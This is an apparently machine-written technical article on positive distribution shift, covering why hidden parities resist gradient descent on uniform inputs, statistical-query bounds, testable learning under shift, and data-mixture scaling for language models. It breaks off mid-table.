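# Positive Distribution Shift and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation

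## Why hidden parities are hard to learn from uniform data

Positive distribution shift means deliberately changing a machine-learning system's training inputs to make a rule easier to learn, while keeping the test inputs the same. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal theory of it. The topic is part of out-of-distribution generalisation, the study of how well a system performs on inputs from a different source than its training data. Most work in that field treats the mismatch as harmful and tries to limit it. Showing that a mismatch can help requires a problem that is hard without one. The usual choice is the hidden parity, a rule that a few dozen examples are enough to determine but that standard training methods fail to find.

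In supervised learning, a learner receives examples, each an input $x$ with its label $y$, and must produce a predictor $h$ that labels new inputs. Training and test inputs are both drawn at random from the same distribution $D$, and an unknown function $f$ supplies the labels. The error of $h$ is the probability that $h(x) \neq f(x)$ for a new $x$ drawn from $D$. In the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, a class of functions is learnable if a single algorithm can, for any $f$ in the class and any $\epsilon > 0$, bring the error within $\epsilon$ of the best the class allows with high probability. Learning is efficient if the number of examples and the running time grow only polynomially in the number $d$ of input coordinates and in $1/\epsilon$, for example as $d^2$ rather than $2^d$.

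The learner of most practical interest is a neural network. A two-layer ReLU network computes

$$N(x) = \sum_j a_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0),$$

where each term of the sum is one neuron and the numbers $a_j$, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are adjustable. Training starts from random values. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the average loss (a penalty for wrong outputs) with respect to the adjustable numbers, and moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent does the same with the average over all the data.

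A parity takes an input of $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and multiplies together the coordinates in some set $S$:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The set $S$ is the support and $k$ is its size. The learner knows that the labels come from a parity but does not know $S$. Under the uniform distribution, every coordinate is an independent fair coin. With $d = 3$ and $S = \{1, 3\}$, the eight equally likely inputs and their labels are these:

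| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | label $x_1x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Among the four rows with $x_1 = +1$, two labels are $+1$ and two are $-1$. The labels split the same way for $x_3$, and for $x_2$, which has no effect on the label. Comparing the label with one coordinate at a time therefore does not distinguish the relevant coordinates from the irrelevant one.

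For every parity with $k \geq 2$, no single coordinate is correlated with the label under uniform inputs. The correlation of coordinate $i$ with the label is the average of $x_i\chi_S(x)$. If $i$ is in $S$, then $x_i$ cancels because $x_i^2 = 1$, which leaves a product of $k - 1$ coordinates. If $i$ is outside $S$, the result is a product of $k + 1$ coordinates. Both products have mean zero only because each coordinate is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, which is why training on biased inputs can remove the difficulty. The same cancellation shows that any two different parities have zero correlation with each other, so the product of 24 of the 25 relevant coordinates would predict the label no better than a coin toss.

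### Enough examples, too many candidates

A hidden parity can be identified from few uniform examples, but finding it may take a lot of computation. With $d = 50$ and $k = 25$, there are about $1.26 \times 10^{14}$ possible supports. Any wrong candidate agrees with the true labels on half of all inputs, so each uniform example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 60 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is roughly one in ten thousand. Medvedev and colleagues note that, in general, on the order of $k \log d$ examples are enough.

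Label noise changes this count only modestly. If each label flips with probability $\eta = 0.1$, the true parity matches about 450 of 500 labels and a wrong one matches about 250. A standard tail bound puts the chance that any of the $10^{14}$ wrong candidates matches 350 or more below one in a thousand, so 500 examples are very likely enough to identify the true parity. But searching through all the candidates soon becomes infeasible. At $d = 100$ and $k = 50$ there are about $10^{29}$ of them, even though the number of noiseless examples needed has only about doubled.

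Without noise, Gaussian elimination finds the support quickly. If we write $+1$ as 0 and $-1$ as 1, multiplication of signs becomes addition modulo 2. Let $s_i$ be 1 if coordinate $i$ belongs to the support and 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation in the unknowns $s_1, \dots, s_d$, and Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another until each unknown stands alone, solves the system in about $d^3$ operations. A number of examples proportional to $d$ suffices, as Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. In the three-bit case, the input $(-1, +1, +1)$ with label $-1$ gives $s_1 = 1$. The input $(-1, -1, +1)$ with label $-1$ gives $s_1 + s_2 = 1$, hence $s_2 = 0$. The input $(+1, -1, -1)$ with label $-1$ gives $s_2 + s_3 = 1$, hence $s_3 = 1$, so the support is $\{1, 3\}$.

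If the second label is flipped, the second equation becomes $s_1 + s_2 = 0$, so $s_2 = 1$, and the third then forces $s_3 = 0$. This one wrong label produces the support $\{1, 2\}$, which misclassifies two coordinates, but the equations remain consistent, so the error goes undetected. Elimination adds equations together, and each addition carries any label errors into the new equation.

One could draw batches of $d$ equations until a batch has no errors. At $\eta = 0.1$, fifty equations are all correct with probability $0.9^{50}$, about one in two hundred, so this is practical for $d = 50$. At $d = 500$ it takes about $10^{23}$ batches. The hardness of noisy parities concerns how running time grows with $d$, and no published method runs in time polynomial in $d$.

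### A theorem about averages

Statistical query methods, a large family, provably fail on this problem, with or without noise. In a statistical query, the learner requests the average of some function $\varphi(x, y)$ of input and label, and receives the answer only up to a tolerance $\tau$. Michael Kearns introduced this model in 1993. It covers much of machine learning, because the gradient of an average loss is also such an average. It does not cover Gaussian elimination, which manipulates individual examples.

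The bound follows from the zero correlation between different parities. Let $\varphi$ take values between $-1$ and $1$. Because $y$ is $\pm 1$, we can write $\varphi(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)y$, and only the average of $b(x)y$, which is the correlation of $b$ with the hidden parity, depends on $S$. The squares of the correlations of $b$ with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can have a correlation with $b$ larger than $\tau$. For all the others, "zero correlation" is an acceptable answer that does not distinguish between them, so a query can eliminate at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. At $\tau = 0.001$ that is a million candidates per query, so $d = 50$ and $k = 25$ requires on the order of $10^8$ queries, each of which takes about a million examples to answer that precisely. In the general form that Medvedev and colleagues cite, the complexity is $d^{\Omega(k)}$,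 meaning that the exponent of $d$ grows at least in proportion to $k$.

Shoshani and Shamir point out two weaknesses of this result as an account of neural networks. The proof lets an adversary choose the small errors in the answers, whereas real gradient descent uses exact averages or random, unbiased estimates of them. The bound is also a worst case over all parities. It implies that some parity is hard for any given algorithm, but doesn't explain why training should fail in practice on a particular one, such as the product of all $d$ coordinates.

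### A conjecture about all algorithms

The hardness of learning hidden parities is conjectured but unproven for algorithms in general. As Medvedev and colleagues state it, the conjecture is that no algorithm learns $k$-sparse parities from uniform inputs in polynomial time at any noise rate above zero, even when $k$ is only about $\log d$. (For constant $k$, trying every support takes about $d^k$ steps, which is polynomial in $d$.) The evidence is that many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed to find one. That kind of evidence is worth reassessing after the autumn of 2026, when AI systems overturned several beliefs that rested on it.

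The Exponential Time Hypothesis assumes that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number $n$ of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. Any lower bound that assumes the hypothesis is no longer supported. The refutation doesn't contradict the conjecture about noisy parities, which excludes only polynomial time, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. These results have had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

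Learning with errors (LWE), a problem about noisy linear equations modulo a number larger than 2, is closer to parities. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on LWE being hard. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain versions of LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial. These versions use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. The speed-up appears when that structure has an extremely large degree (Ryan (2026), *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). A panel of cryptographers reviewed the work, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) records that Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on the unstructured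 ones. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described generic LWE as "apparently still standing" (Aaronson (2026), *Now It Can Be Told*).

The inputs of a uniform parity problem are independent and have no algebraic structure, so unstructured LWE is the closer analogue. The relevant advance there is the classical algorithm in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (Hu, 2026), which runs in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$. The algorithm saves a factor of $\ln\ln n$ in the exponent, which stays below 3 until $n$ passes five hundred million, and its running time is still very far from polynomial.

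None of these results contradicts the conjecture, and it has not been publicly refuted. It is probably somewhat less likely to be true than it seemed a year ago, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis had also survived long scrutiny. Aaronson also mentioned rumours of unpublished attacks on current encryption, which he could neither trace nor dismiss. Even a fast algorithm for noisy parities would not change the statistical-query bound or make gradient descent any better at the task.

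### Gradient descent on uniform inputs

Neural networks can represent parities, but training has difficulty finding suitable weights from a random start. The label depends only on the sum of the $k$ relevant coordinates. This sum takes $k + 1$ different values, and the label alternates from each value to the next, so a network with $k + 1$ ReLU neurons and weights of modest size can fit it exactly.

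Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that gradient descent on full batches, with a little noise in each step, learns randomly chosen parities of size $k$ in polynomial time if and only if $k$ is constant. Their bound makes the mechanism visible. For noise level $\sigma$ and batch size $m$, the error is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4},$$

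where $J$ is the total gradient that would accumulate if the labels were random, and CP, the cross-predictability, measures how well one function drawn from the class predicts another on average. For parities of size $k$ it is about one divided by the number of possible supports. With large batches and a growing $k$ the second term vanishes, and the network is left guessing.

With a batch of a single example, the term $1/m$ is large and the bound is vacuous. Abbe and Sandon showed that the bound cannot be extended to this case, because SGD on single examples, with a specially constructed network and starting weights, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Such a network is a computer program encoded as weights, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary network does. But it does mean that any claim that gradient descent cannot learn parities has to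 specify the network, the starting weights and the batches.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) reviews work showing that, for constant $k$, ordinary two-layer networks can learn parities from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the statistical-query bound. That number is practical for $k = 2$ or 3 but soon becomes impractical for larger $k$.

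The full parity, with $k = d$, has only one possible support, so a statistical-query algorithm could output it without searching. Shoshani and Shamir nevertheless proved that training fails for two-layer ReLU networks that start from Gaussian weights and receive a small Gaussian perturbation at every step. Their theorem applies to each fixed parity of sufficient size. In their analysis, the loss is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and $-1$ for one that computes the parity. The gradient for a given neuron depends on the correlation between the parity and the event that the neuron is active, and for Gaussian weights the average square of that correlation is below $6e^{-k/4}$. This signal is so weak that the perturbations dominate and the weights move randomly. The loss stays within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in $k$.

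The constants in this theorem are large. For a network of 1,000 neurons, 1,000 steps and perturbations of unit variance, its conditions require a support of about 1,650 coordinates. The theorem therefore explains how the difficulty grows, but the evidence that training already fails at moderate $d$ is still empirical.

Much depends on the Gaussian start. Abbe and colleagues compared it with starting weights that are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and found that the full parity then becomes learnable to perfect accuracy in polynomially many steps. A neuron with such weights computes a whole number, $w \cdot x$. The product $w_jx_j$ equals $-1$ in exactly $(d - w \cdot x)/2$ places, and therefore

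$$\prod_{j} x_j = (-1)^{(d - w\cdot x)/2}\prod_j w_j .$$

A neuron with $\pm 1$ weights in effect counts the coordinates where the input differs from the weights. This count determines the parity of the entire input up to a fixed sign, so training only has to combine the neurons. With about $d^4$ ReLU neurons, one full gradient step on the output weights is enough. Neurons with Gaussian weights do not compute this count, and the same network initialized with them does no better than guessing in polynomially many steps, for any parity on at least half of the coordinates. The full parity can still be learned if the $\pm 1$ weights are perturbed by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation up to order $1/d$, but learning fails if the standard deviation is a large enough constant. Abbe and colleagues left the range in between open.

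The favourable initialisation works because the support contains all the coordinates or all but a constant number of them. SGD with large batches and limited gradient precision fails to learn the parity on a fully connected network when the support size $k$ and the number of remaining coordinates $d - k$ both grow. This holds for every initialisation that treats the input coordinates alike, and it covers the case where the hidden support is half the coordinates.

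## What makes a distribution shift positive

Most research on distribution shift studies a mismatch that nobody chose. Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to detect pedestrians in New York but has pictures only from California. The learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution $D'$, often with unlabelled inputs from the target distribution $D$.

### Bounding or detecting a harmful shift

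The classical tool is an upper bound on the target error. Suppose one function $f$ labels the inputs from both distributions and belongs to the class $H$ from which the learner picks its predictor $h$. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the two distributions in how often two members of the class disagree:

$$\mathrm{disc}(D', D) = \max_{h, h' \in H} \left| \Pr_{D'}[h \neq h'] - \Pr_{D}[h \neq h'] \right| .$$

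If $L_{D,f}(h)$ denotes the error of $h$ on $D$, setting $h' = f$ gives

$$L_{D,f}(h) \leq L_{D',f}(h) + \mathrm{disc}(D', D).$$

When no member of the class fits both distributions well, the bound has a further term for that.

For parities, this bound is a poor guide for choosing training data. Suppose the target distribution $D$ is uniform, and $D'$ is an equal mixture of uniform inputs and inputs whose coordinates each have mean 0.96. If two supports differ in $t$ coordinates, their parities disagree on half of the uniform inputs and on a fraction $1/2 - 0.96^t/4$ of the training inputs. The gap is largest at $t = 1$, so the discrepancy is 0.24. The bound therefore guarantees only that a parity that fits $D'$ perfectly has a target error of at most 24%. Its actual error is zero, because every wrong parity errs on at least 26% of the training inputs. The discrepancy vanishes when $D' =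 D$, even though gradient descent has trouble learning from that distribution, because the bound accounts for closeness to the target but not for computation.

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, object that bounds of this type rarely guarantee high accuracy on the target. They assume instead that an unknown projection of the features unites source and target, and show that a learner then needs far fewer target samples. Discrepancy is also hard to compute. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate it in principle, but the calculation takes exponential time even for halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, cite this as a reason to study learners that may abstain from predicting.

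In testable learning with distribution shift (TDS), the learner either accepts or rejects the whole test set. With high probability, its predictor must have error at most $\epsilon$ on the target distribution $D$ if it accepts, and it must accept if $D' = D$. A PQ learner accepts or rejects individual points. It returns a predictor $h$ and a selector $g$, which may reject at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the inputs from $D'$. The probability that an input from $D$ passes the selector and $h$ mislabels it must also be at most $\epsilon$. The selector may reject any fraction of the inputs from $D$.

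For noiseless parities, for example, the selector can accept exactly those inputs that, written in zeros and ones, are sums modulo 2 of training inputs. Their labels follow from the training labels, so the predictor never errs on them. Each training input outside the span of the earlier ones enlarges that span, which can happen at most $d$ times, so after $m$ examples the selector rejects on average at most about $d/m$ of the inputs from $D'$. With $d = 50$ and 5,000 examples, that is 1%. But if the first coordinate is $+1$ in all the training data, the selector rejects every target input where that coordinate is $-1$, which is half of the inputs under the uniform distribution.

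Earlier work had turned PQ learners into TDS learners. Klivans and colleagues proved the converse: any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution yields an efficient PQ learner for the same class. Their construction first runs the TDS learner. If it accepts, its predictor is accurate on $D$ and the selector can accept everything. If it rejects, its decision distinguishes a batch of $m$ inputs from $D$ from a batch of the same size from $D'$. Replacing the inputs in one batch with those in the other, one at a time, changes the probability of acceptance by a constant in total, so at least one replacement changes it by order $1/m$. That replacement gives a test that identifies which distribution a single input came from slightly better than chance.

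Repeated tests of this sort divide the inputs into regions. Where the TDS learner accepts, its predictor labels the inputs. The selector rejects regions that contain almost only target inputs, and regions that contain almost only training inputs hardly affect the target error. Standard boosting, which combines many weak tests by reweighting the data, would not work here, because a predictor that is accurate on a reweighted test distribution may be inaccurate on $D$ itself.

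Because of this equivalence, the known difficulties of PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. An efficient PQ or TDS learner for halfspaces that assumes nothing about $D'$ would also solve the long-standing open problem of learning DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) in the PAC model. This obstacle disappears if the learner can choose some of its training inputs and request their labels before it sees the test set. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces in this setting.

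### A shift that someone chooses

Positive distribution shift makes the whole of $D'$ a choice. The base definition of Medvedev and colleagues concerns a learning rule $A$, a target $(D, f)$ and a class $H$. Training on $D'$ counts as PDS learning if, whatever excess error $\epsilon > 0$ one permits, $m(\epsilon)$ examples are enough to ensure that

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim (D', f)^{m(\epsilon)}}\left[ L_{D,f}(A(S')) \right] \leq L_{D,f}(H) + \epsilon$$

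and $A$ produces its predictor within a running time of $T(\epsilon)$.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D$ | the target distribution, on which errors count |
| $D'$ | the training distribution |
| $f$ | the rule from input to label, the same for $D$ and $D'$; it may be random, with a fresh draw for each example, which covers label noise |
| $S'$ | the training set: $m(\epsilon)$ independent inputs from $D'$ with labels from $f$ |
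| $A(S')$ | the predictor that $A$ produces from $S'$ |
| $L_{D,f}(h)$ | the error of $h$ on $D$ |
| $L_{D,f}(H)$ | the lowest error within the class $H$: zero if $f$ belongs to $H$, and $\eta$ if $f$ is a member of $H$ with label noise $\eta$ |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the average over training sets |
| $\epsilon$ | the permitted excess error |

The training distribution $D'$ is only the source of $S'$ and need not resemble $D$. Ordinary learning is the case $D' = D$. A distribution shift is positive when some $D'$ other than $D$ achieves the inequality with a smaller $m$ or a smaller $T$ than $D$ does.

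As it stands, the definition is trivially satisfied for any given $D$ and $f$, because $A$ can ignore its data and print $f$. This requires no examples, takes only the time needed to write $f$ down, and works with any $D'$. Even a noisy parity on 25 of 50 coordinates would count as learned. The solution, as in the PAC model, is to require one learning rule to work for every $f$ in the class. It then matters whether $D'$ is chosen before or after $f$. In f-PDS, $D'$ may depend on $f$, so the inputs could encode $f$. In D-DS-PAC, $D'$ may depend only on $D$ and the class, and in R-DS-PAC, it is drawn at random without knowledge of $f$.

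### Better proportions for the same exam

The term comes from Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, who studied problems that are already tractable and where only the proportions of the training data are open. Their opening example is an exam with 90% of the questions on European history and 10% on Chinese history. The student finds both topics equally familiar and equally difficult, and has 100 hours. If the error on a topic after $n$ hours is $1/n$, three study plans compare as follows:

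| Hours (European / Chinese) | Error from European questions | Error from Chinese questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 0.9/90 = 1.0% | 0.1/10 = 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 75 / 25 | 0.9/75 = 1.2% | 0.1/25 = 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 50 / 50 | 0.9/50 = 1.8% | 0.1/50 = 0.2% | 2.0% |

Matching study time to the exam's proportions is no better than ignoring them. Under the 90/10 plan, moving an hour from European to Chinese history adds 0.011 percentage points of error from European history questions but removes 0.091 from Chinese history questions, because the first few hours on a topic reduce error the most.

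For the general rule, let topic $i$ have share $p_i$ of the test and $q_i$ of the $N$ training examples, and let the error on a topic after $n$ examples be $A/n^\alpha$ with $0 < \alpha \leq 1$. The test error is

$$L(q) = \sum_i p_i \frac{A}{(q_i N)^\alpha} .$$

At the minimum, moving a little data from one topic to another makes no difference, so the derivatives with respect to all the shares have a common size $\lambda$:

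$$\frac{\alpha\, p_i A}{N^\alpha q_i^{1+\alpha}} = \lambda, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad q_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the best training shares are proportional to the square roots of the test shares, so their ratio is $\sqrt{0.9} : \sqrt{0.1}$, or 3 to 1. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the best split is about 81/19, and the gain is small, with error falling from 12.65% to 12.29%. If the training examples are drawn at random with shares $q_i$, the number per topic fluctuates, but Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues prove that the effect is negligible for large $N$.

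Substituting the two choices of $q$ gives

$$L_{\text{matched}} = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} \sum_i p_i^{1-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{best}} = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} \left( \sum_i p_i^{1/(1+\alpha)} \right)^{1+\alpha} .$$

Both errors fall as $N^{-\alpha}$, so the shift improves the constant but not the rate. In the exam example, the constant is 2 for the matched plan and 1.6 for the better one, so 80 hours on the better plan give the same error as 100 on the matched plan. A larger case has 100 topics with $\alpha = 0.28$, and one topic makes up 70% of the test. The paper reports a saving of about 25% of the examples, but its formula gives 20%. By that formula, the saving peaks at slightly below 25%, when the main topic makes up almost 90% of the test.

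When the exponents differ between topics, the topics with the slowest learning curves determine the total error, so the best plan gives them a larger share of the data as the total amount $N$ grows. If one topic has exponent 1/2 and another has exponent 1, the second topic's share should shrink as $N^{-1/4}$, becoming ten times smaller when there is ten thousand times as much data.

The same proportions are best under a simple form of transfer, in which every example helps equally with every other topic. In standard models of multi-task learning, the error on topic $k$ is the sum of two terms, one that falls with the total number of examples and one that falls with the number of examples of topic $k$. The choice of shares does not affect the first term, so the calculation above applies to the second. The rule no longer holds if transfer is unequal, for example if training on code improves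 a model's mathematics more than training on mathematics improves its code.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues also proved that, with at least three components and no transfer between them, such gains exist for all test proportions except a set of measure zero, provided at least one component's error depends on the amount of data. Let $g_i(q_i)$ be the expected error on component $i$ after $N$ random draws, which is a polynomial in $q_i$. If matching the test proportions is optimal, then $p_i g_i'(p_i)$ must be the same for all $i$. This condition is a polynomial equation in the proportions, so it holds either on a set of measure zero or everywhere. If it holds everywhere, then with three components one can vary $p_i$ while keeping $p_j$ fixed, so $x g_i'(x)$ must be a constant $C$. Then $g_i(x)$ is $C \ln x$ plus a constant, but $g_i$ is a polynomial, so $C = 0$ and the error never changes.

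The argument fails with two components, because $p_2$ is always $1 - p_1$. A counterexample is a learner that has two facts to memorise and draws two examples. Its error is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest at $q = p$ for every $p$. The theorem also does not quantify the gain, which can be too small to matter.

### When the rate itself improves

Memorisation is a case where the rate changes. Suppose the learner knows exactly the facts it has seen, the $k$-th most common fact appears in the test with frequency proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, and there are at least as many facts as the $N$ training examples. Matched sampling reaches only facts with frequency of about $1/N$ or more, which are roughly the first $N^{2/3}$. The error is the fraction of the test made up of the remaining facts, which is of order $N^{-1/3}$.

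Under the optimal distribution, the expected number of copies of a fact grows only with the logarithm of its frequency. The examples are therefore spread over roughly the $2N/3$ most frequent facts, and the error falls as $N^{-1/2}$. With a million examples, the optimal distribution reaches several hundred thousand facts, compared with on the order of ten thousand under matched sampling. Halving the error takes four times the data under the optimal distribution and eight times under matched sampling.

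Based on this calculation, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues ran an experiment with a language model of about 50 million parameters. They defined 100,000 "skills", each a random function from one digit to another, and tested the model on chains of them, with frequencies again proportional to $k^{-1.5}$. If each step succeeds independently, the accuracy on a chain is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of its length, so a 12% error on 30 steps corresponds to about 0.4% per step. At that error rate, most failures come from rare skills. When 70% of the training data were test-like chains and 30% were single-skill exercises in which all skills were equally frequent, the model reached 12% error on 30-skill chains after 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 4.1 billion when it trained on chains alone. The speed-up was 2.5 times on chains of 10 skills and 2.2 times on chains of 50. The exercises are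 also shorter and simpler than the chains, so the speed-up may come partly from the change in format as well as the change in frequencies.

*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) added a second case, in linear regression. It studies inputs with infinitely many directions of decreasing variance. Along direction $j$, the variance is $j^{-a}$ in the target distribution and $j^{-b}$ in the training distribution. The same linear function, with some noise, generates the labels in both. If $\delta = a - b$ is positive, the training distribution has the heavier tail, so directions with little variance in the target have more variance in training.

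Estimating direction $j$ from $n$ examples leaves an error equal to its target variance divided by $n$ times its training variance, up to constants, which is $1/(n j^{\delta})$. If the learner estimates the first $m$ directions and ignores the others, the total is about

$$m^{-2s} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \leq m} j^{-\delta},$$

where $s$ measures how little the function depends on the later directions. Without a shift the second term is $m/n$, and the best $m$ gives an error of order $n^{-2s/(1+2s)}$. With $0 < \delta < 1$ it is about $m^{1-\delta}/n$, and the error becomes $n^{-2s/(1+2s-\delta)}$. For $s = 1$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so a tenfold reduction in error takes about 18 times as much data in place of 32. These are the best exponents that any estimator can reach. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, attains both up to logarithmic factors if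 $s \leq b$ and the penalty is well chosen. A training distribution with a lighter tail than the target makes the exponent worse.

The power-law model has a fixed number of topics, so changing their proportions only multiplies the amount of data for each by a constant. In memorisation and in this regression problem, the number of facts or directions that can be learned grows with the data, and the shift changes how fast it grows. A shift can therefore improve the rate on a real learning problem only if the problem has a long tail of things still to learn.

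Wu and colleagues also prove a narrower theorem about adding data. Combining $n$ target examples with $n^{\gamma}$ auxiliary ones gives a better exponent than either set alone only if $\delta > 1$ and $\gamma$ lies between $1 - \delta/(1+2s)$ and 1. When they trained an 81.5-million-parameter model on StackExchange questions and answers together with other text, loss fell faster at $\gamma = 1.25$, but there was no noticeable improvement at 0.75 or 1.75. The experiment agrees only loosely with the theorem, because 1.25 is outside the theorem's range.

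### Data mixtures for language models

Developers of language models must choose proportions of web text, code, books and other domains, and much recent work tries to predict the best ones. The largest reported gains are substantial. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixing method behind the Olmo 3 models. In tests on models with a billion parameters, the best mixture needed about a third as many training steps as the "natural" one, in which each domain counts in proportion to its size. The tests measured performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense questions. The natural mixture does not match the distribution of those tasks, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of training on a distribution other than the target.

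The evidence is divided on whether a mixture can change the rate. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, fitted formulas to small training runs and predicted the loss of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Making the constants depend on the mixture often improved the predictions, but making the exponents depend on it never helped significantly. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, found that the exponent for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was 0.45 for one full mixture and 0.18 for the same mixture without code. The two findings may be compatible, since Shukor and colleagues never removed a domain entirely in the runs they used for fitting, but gave each one a minimum share.

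Hamidieh and colleagues base their estimates mostly on 52 existing models and describe these estimates as associations. They also trained new models on mixtures that their formula ranked as best and worst, and the ranking held. In their fits, mathematical text is associated with faster improvement on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, than code is, which is clearly transfer from mathematics to code.

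These studies are hard to use as evidence for *Shift is Good* because they involve transfer between domains. The pure mixture effect requires that the error on a domain depend only on the number of examples from that domain. Raising the share of code in a fixed budget adds code examples and removes others, but it also changes what the model learns about mathematics from code. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, add a third mechanism. They assume that domains have common skills in common and differ in the rare ones, so that the domains must share a model's limited capacity. A worse result in mathematics after an increase in code could then come from fewer mathematical examples, lost transfer or lost capacity, and one cannot tell which from a fitted curve of loss against proportions. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues themselves expect transfer to dominate in such studies.

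### Samples or computation

In every case since the exam, matched training also succeeds if the learner gets more data. But a few hundred noisy uniform examples already determine a hidden parity when $d = 50$, so a shift can do little to reduce $m(\epsilon)$. To help, it has to reduce $T(\epsilon)$, the time needed to find the support.

Medvedev and colleagues argue that this computational benefit is the main one in practice. In principle, a large network can be learned from roughly as many examples as it has parameters, but finding good weights is provably hard in the worst case. Training nevertheless succeeds, so the problems solved in practice must not be worst cases, and a good training distribution is one way to avoid them. They also point out that developers compete largely over training data, while the algorithm stays mostly standard.

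The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the number of examples that suffices in principle may be more than exist, in which case saving samples is valuable in itself. In experiments in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the mixture chosen with the fitted law repeated a small Wikipedia set 35 times. The best weighting of scarce domains also depended on their size, with proportional weights giving a lower average loss than equal weights when data were scarce and a higher one when data were plentiful. Chen and colleagues built limits on repetition into their method because some mixtures require more text than a domain contains.

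Worst-case hardness results are also weak evidence about ordinary data. They show that no efficient algorithm can learn certain combinations of network and distribution, but natural text may be far from these hard cases even without a deliberate shift.

The two benefits are also hard to separate by measurement. When a model sees each example once, the number of examples and the amount of computation rise together, so the $N$ in *Shift is Good* can equally stand for training steps. The mixture that needed a third of the steps therefore reduced both. We could attribute such a reduction to computation only if we knew that the original data already contained enough information to find a good predictor. We can check this for parities by counting the candidates, but nobody has a comparable calculation for language.

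## Mixing uniform data with data biased on the hidden support

On uniform inputs, no single coordinate of a hidden parity is correlated with the label, so gradient descent has no signal to start from. Adding training inputs in which the relevant coordinates all agree can supply this correlation. Constructing those inputs requires knowing the support, so this approach falls under f-PDS, the most permissive form of positive distribution shift.

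Medvedev and colleagues call a class $H$ f-PDS learnable if there is a learning rule $A$, with sample size $m(\epsilon)$ and running time $T(\epsilon)$ polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, such that for every target distribution $D$ and every function $f$ in the class, some training distribution $D'$ satisfies the PDS inequality. The inequality states that, for every $\epsilon > 0$, $A$ trained on $D'$ has an average error on $D$ of at most $L_{D,f}(H) + \epsilon$. Because $D'$ is chosen after $D$ and $f$, it may depend on both.

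### The mixture in five dimensions

The training distribution for a parity with support $S$ is

$$D' = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Unif}(\{\pm1\}^d) + \tfrac12\, D_S .$$

Half of the inputs are uniform, and the other half come from $D_S$. Under $D_S$, the coordinates in $S$ are all $+1$ or all $-1$ with equal probability, and the remaining coordinates are independent and uniform on $\{-1, +1\}$. In both halves, the label is the parity.

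Take $d = 5$ and $S = \{1, 2, 3\}$. The label depends only on how many of the three relevant coordinates are $-1$, or equivalently on their sum:

| Number of −1s in $S$ | Sum over $S$ | Label | Share of uniform inputs | Share of $D_S$ | Share of $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | +1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/16 |
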